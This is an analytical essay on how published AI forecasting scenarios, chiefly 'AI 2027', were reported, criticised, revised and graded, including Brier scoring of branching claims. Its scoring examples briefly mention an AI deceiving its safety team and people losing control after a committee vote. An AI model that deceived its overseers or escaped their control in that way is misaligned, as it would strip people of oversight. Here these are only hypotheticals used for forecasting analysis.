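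The following survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about benefits. With rapid progress, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, instead of 85, and about 1.1 million fewer people to die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. But forecasters expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat in either scenario. Across the two surveys, forecasters expected rapid progress to be better for health but worse for catastrophic risk, so a reader who saw only one survey would get a one-sided picture.

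If the same experts answered for both scenarios, a contrast effect could have raised the 10% estimate for catastrophe and lowered the 2% estimate. The institute could check for this by giving each scenario to a different half of the panel.

Even if the gap were accurate, it would not measure how much a government could reduce the risk by slowing AI down, because experts who imagine rapid progress may also imagine fierce competition and weak regulation, which could cause disasters themselves. The institute therefore says its comparison only partly identifies the extra risk from speed. If half of the difference between 2% and 10% came from competition and weak regulation, slowing progress without changing either would lower the risk from 10% to 6%.

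## How published AI scenarios were read and how they fared

Without a randomised test of *AI 2027*, the best evidence of how readers took it is its public reception. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario drew more attention than the team had expected, roughly the 90th percentile of Lifland's own expectations. Most of the response was positive, and some people who disagreed with the scenario still thought it worth reading. But the year in the title led more readers to focus on dates than the team had expected. Many came away thinking that powerful AI could arrive soon, as the team wanted. Others focused on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

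When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Anyone who saw only the title would have missed this, because it gives a single year.

### A delay that newspapers exaggerated

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave a new estimate of "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The team released a new forecasting model soon afterwards. The Guardian then reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers ran similar stories. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed three kinds of mistake in this coverage:

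- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with a different statistic from the new model.
- The same four newspapers attributed the new model's main result to Kokotajlo, although the website had produced it with Lifland's estimates.

The second mistake is easy to make, because the website got the new statistic by running the model once with every input set to its median. The result is not a median, and it can be very different from the median date of many runs with varying inputs. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so a single run with median inputs gives two years. But both stages take one year only 36% of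 the time, and the median for the whole project is six years.

Subtracting one median from another can mislead in a similar way. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for automated programming and AGI were about three years apart, but that his median for the time between the two milestones was about 1.25 years.

By January 2026, Lifland's median forecast for AGI had moved back by about three and a half years since AI 2027 was published, and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half. Comparing the year in the title with Lifland's new median of January 2035 suggests a delay of eight years, but his median at publication was already later than 2027.

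The AI Futures Project was partly responsible for the confusion. It had mentioned its uncertainty several times in the scenario, but it did not add a note about its mode and medians to the foreword until November 2025. The team stated on the model's website whose estimates were displayed, but journalists naturally associated the project with Kokotajlo, its best-known member. The team has since made his estimates the default.

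### A strong story and a weak model

In mid-2025 the computational physicist and blogger titotal, who later found the error in the LEAP survey, published a long criticism of the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. The blogger suspected that the scenario had spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous, and that casual readers would see the graphs and assume the forecast had a solid empirical basis.

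The model extrapolated AI's "time horizon", the length of programming task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It started at 15 minutes in 2025 and doubled in the first 4.5 months. In one version, which the forecasters considered about 40% likely, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of such doublings is finite:

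4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still in 2026. A curve like this could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but titotal thought it needed much stronger evidence than the team had offered. The historical data had only 11 points, and titotal showed that another curve fitted them about equally well but gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

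The team accepted some of these points, promised corrections and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. It still considered superhuman programmers a serious possibility by 2027 and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. Lifland later told AXRP that titotal and an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, had made some good points, but that titotal had been too dismissive of this kind of work.

The flaws were not trivial. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. (The other reason was an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.)

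However, the scenario's date was based largely on Kokotajlo's judgement and predated the flawed model. His median was already 2027 when the team began writing, so correcting the model didn't remove the original basis for the date. Readers who trusted 2027 because of the graphs had misunderstood where it came from, which supports titotal's complaint about presentation. Nobody has measured how many readers made this mistake.

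titotal concluded that people should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland broadly agreed, but replied that it is hard to choose such a plan without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are. This is the same disagreement that climate researchers had about scenario probabilities.

### Later dates, then much earlier ones

The team's forecasts had been changing for years before newspapers reported the changes. The table gives median dates for AGI, which the team defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team reconstructed some early entries from old comments.

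| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two authors' AGI forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about three years apart when they published the scenario. Most of that change came from Lifland, who said he had been surprised by AI's progress and had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. The time he spent around those people is a reason not to treat the two forecasts as independent.

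The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) replaced these later dates with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is a system so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. One reason for the change was that researchers at AI companies kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI research would soon be automated, though the team gave this little weight.

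In August the forecast timelines became slightly shorter again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also specified that the forecasts would now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. The team admitted that it had not been clear about this before and that some authors had already been making the assumption. Part of any difference between forecasts from before and after August may therefore come from the change in definition.

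The sharpest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

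The team made its conditional forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 mainly because of METR's report. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. In early 2026 he had also put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%, well below the new range of 35–65%.

Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and with their main model, which gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. But much of the evidence came from one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. The figure of 1.7 is about 2 raised to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

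Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but objects to this use of it. Faster AI research is evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but it gives no reason to change their mind to someone who expects a shortage of data to hold AI back in other fields. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

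The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said that without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought that many people were belatedly reacting to what the AI companies had been reporting for months.

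The later median dates forecast in 2025 did not refute *AI 2027*, since they still left a substantial chance of AGI in 2027. The November update does not confirm the scenario either, because it is also a forecast. The update does show that the team's model could be badly wrong in either direction. titotal had worried that weak modelling made AI progress look too fast, but in 2026 an improved version of the model underestimated that progress.

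### Grading the scenario's first predictions

*AI 2027* contains enough dates and figures for people to check it against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 was, overall, about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
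| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among top American companies |

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged by category, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of AI progress than the other measures. This lowered their own score, and they also published the alternative figures.

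Another difficulty was that, by its own account, the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, which was the starting point for that measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario has AI's contribution rising from 20% to 40% in a year, but it actually rises from 5% to 20%. Progress is zero when measured from the scenario's starting point, but 15 of the expected 20 points, or 75% of the predicted pace, when measured from the true one.

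The authors also used the grade to make a forecast. In the scenario, AI automates programming around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027. They then moved the date to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

This method assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. It is useful for revenue or test scores but makes less sense for political events, which may never happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, but by August the team had seen no sign of this. It is hard to say whether that prediction was late or wrong.

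By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the overall pace from 65% to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. Some of this rise may come from a change in what the team graded. The August evaluation dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 computing predictions. The team had reasons to concentrate on newer predictions, but readers can't treat the whole rise as an acceleration. The largest miss in August was on a measure of how much the public cared about AI. The team judged the section on early 2026, which covers automated programming, very accurate.

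Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. According to Epoch AI's review of that survey, overestimating test scores is not a reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views much. Forecasters disagree about what such scores mean for AGI, so a missed score is only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

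### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Part of the interest in *AI 2027* came from the success of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He published it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and it described each year from 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander introduced it on Astral Codex Ten with the words "He got it all right", but then listed several errors.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divided the first three years into 35 claims and graded each one.

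| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The evaluation's own totals are 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

This is a good record for such specific claims. Accuracy fell for later years, and the share of correct claims for 2024 was slightly more than half the share for 2022. Giving half credit for partly correct claims raises the overall score from 54% to 67%.

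According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, one person spent about an hour grading the predictions, relying mostly on intuition and an occasional web search, then changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, who did not check every claim. In 2026 Kokotajlo evaluated the essay himself for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. An author knows best what a prediction meant, but that knowledge also makes it easier to find an interpretation that came true. A better test would use several graders who did not know the author and had agreed on scoring rules beforehand.

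### Why a partial match looks like a success

Many sentences in a story were not written as testable predictions. *AI 2027* describes coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and "sometimes saving hours or even days". Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this prediction right in spirit because people were using agents more autonomously, although they did not think agents were used much through Slack. A stricter grader could mark the passage partly wrong. In August 2025, some critics had already rejected the scenario's comparison of AI agents to employees.

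Vague wording also lets the grader choose the standard. The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently", and Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as correct. A reader commented that the word had suggested daily or weekly updates, which had not happened. Other statements carry little risk of being wrong. The authors admitted that their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it, and called it an easy prediction.

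Even a forecast with an exact number can be graded generously. AI 2027 forecast that SWE-bench scores would rise 13 points from 72%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, called the forecast "remarkably close" because a model released in late September had scored 82%, a gain of 10 points. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5%, a gain of only 2.5 points, and called progress surprisingly slow. The 82% score was a later result and apparently came from a different way of running the test.

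Graders also know what happened, so they tend to notice the parts of a scenario that resemble it. They may not look for important events that the scenario left out, since there is no sentence to mark wrong. A scenario with 35 claims could be right about most of them and still omit the year's most important development.

Partial credit can change a forecaster's success rate. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that publishes predictions, graded its ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Giving half credit for partial hits raises its success rate from 20% to 45%. For the 59 older predictions, it raises the rate only from 53% to 59%. The report points out that a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well but tell readers nothing. Graders therefore need to consider how surprising each prediction was.

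Some graders now try to limit their own discretion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which assesses Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on the race to AGI, stated in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It judged three predictions on track, two open and two too early to grade. It judged one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade.

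### How to score a story that forks

The remedy for most of these problems is to turn the story into separate claims before the events happen. Each claim needs a date, a threshold, a source that will settle it and a probability. A grader can then use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and someone who always answers 50% will score 0.25.

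Suppose *AI 2027*, which gave no such probability, had given a 60% chance that an AI system would score at least 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The claim was false, so the forecast's score would be (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. A sceptic who had said 20% would score 0.04. The dispute over "remarkably close" would not affect either score, because 74.5% and 82% are both below 85%. This method counts a near miss the same as a complete failure, but authors can deal with that by giving separate probabilities for scores of at least 75%, 80% and 85%.

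The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. If an author believes that a claim has a 70% chance of being true and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If the same author claims to be certain instead, the expected score is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1², or 0.30, which is worse.

Many of the probabilities in a branching scenario are conditional. The table uses the invented probabilities from the earlier example about the committee vote in *AI 2027* and shows the Brier scores for three possible outcomes. A dash means that the grader does not score the claim.

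| Claim | Probability | No vote takes place | Vote to continue; people lose control | Vote to slow down; people keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee votes on whether to keep using a dangerous AI | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| If there is a vote, it is to continue | 70% | – | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| If the vote is to continue, people lose control | 90% | – | 0.01 | – |
| If the vote is to slow down, people keep control | 40% | – | – | 0.36 |

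If the committee slows down, nobody learns whether continuing would have led to disaster, so the race ending can't be marked right. It shouldn't be marked wrong either, because its authors never said the committee was certain to continue. The grader should average only the claims that events have settled and compare the result with another forecaster's score on the same claims.

Most likely, no vote takes place. The authors then score an excellent 0.01 for saying that their scenario probably wouldn't happen, but their views on what follows the fork remain untested. A useful list therefore needs claims that can be checked sooner, such as whether a company reports that its best model has deceived its safety team, or whether a government gains the power to stop a training run.

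Claims from one scenario also tend to succeed or fail together. A chip shortage could make a dozen predictions about computing power, revenue and test scores fail at once, and a grader who counted them as independent errors would be too harsh. Likewise, a dozen successes may reflect one good guess about the chip supply.

The authors' latest forecasts need the same treatment because they also depend on a condition. If AGI arrives before 2028 without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an author who said 65% will score about 0.12 and one who said 35% about 0.42. If it doesn't arrive by then, the scores are reversed. If governments or companies do slow AI down substantially, the grader must set the forecasts aside. The authors should define a "substantial" slowdown in advance, because otherwise they could use a company's six-week pause to excuse a forecast that would have failed anyway.
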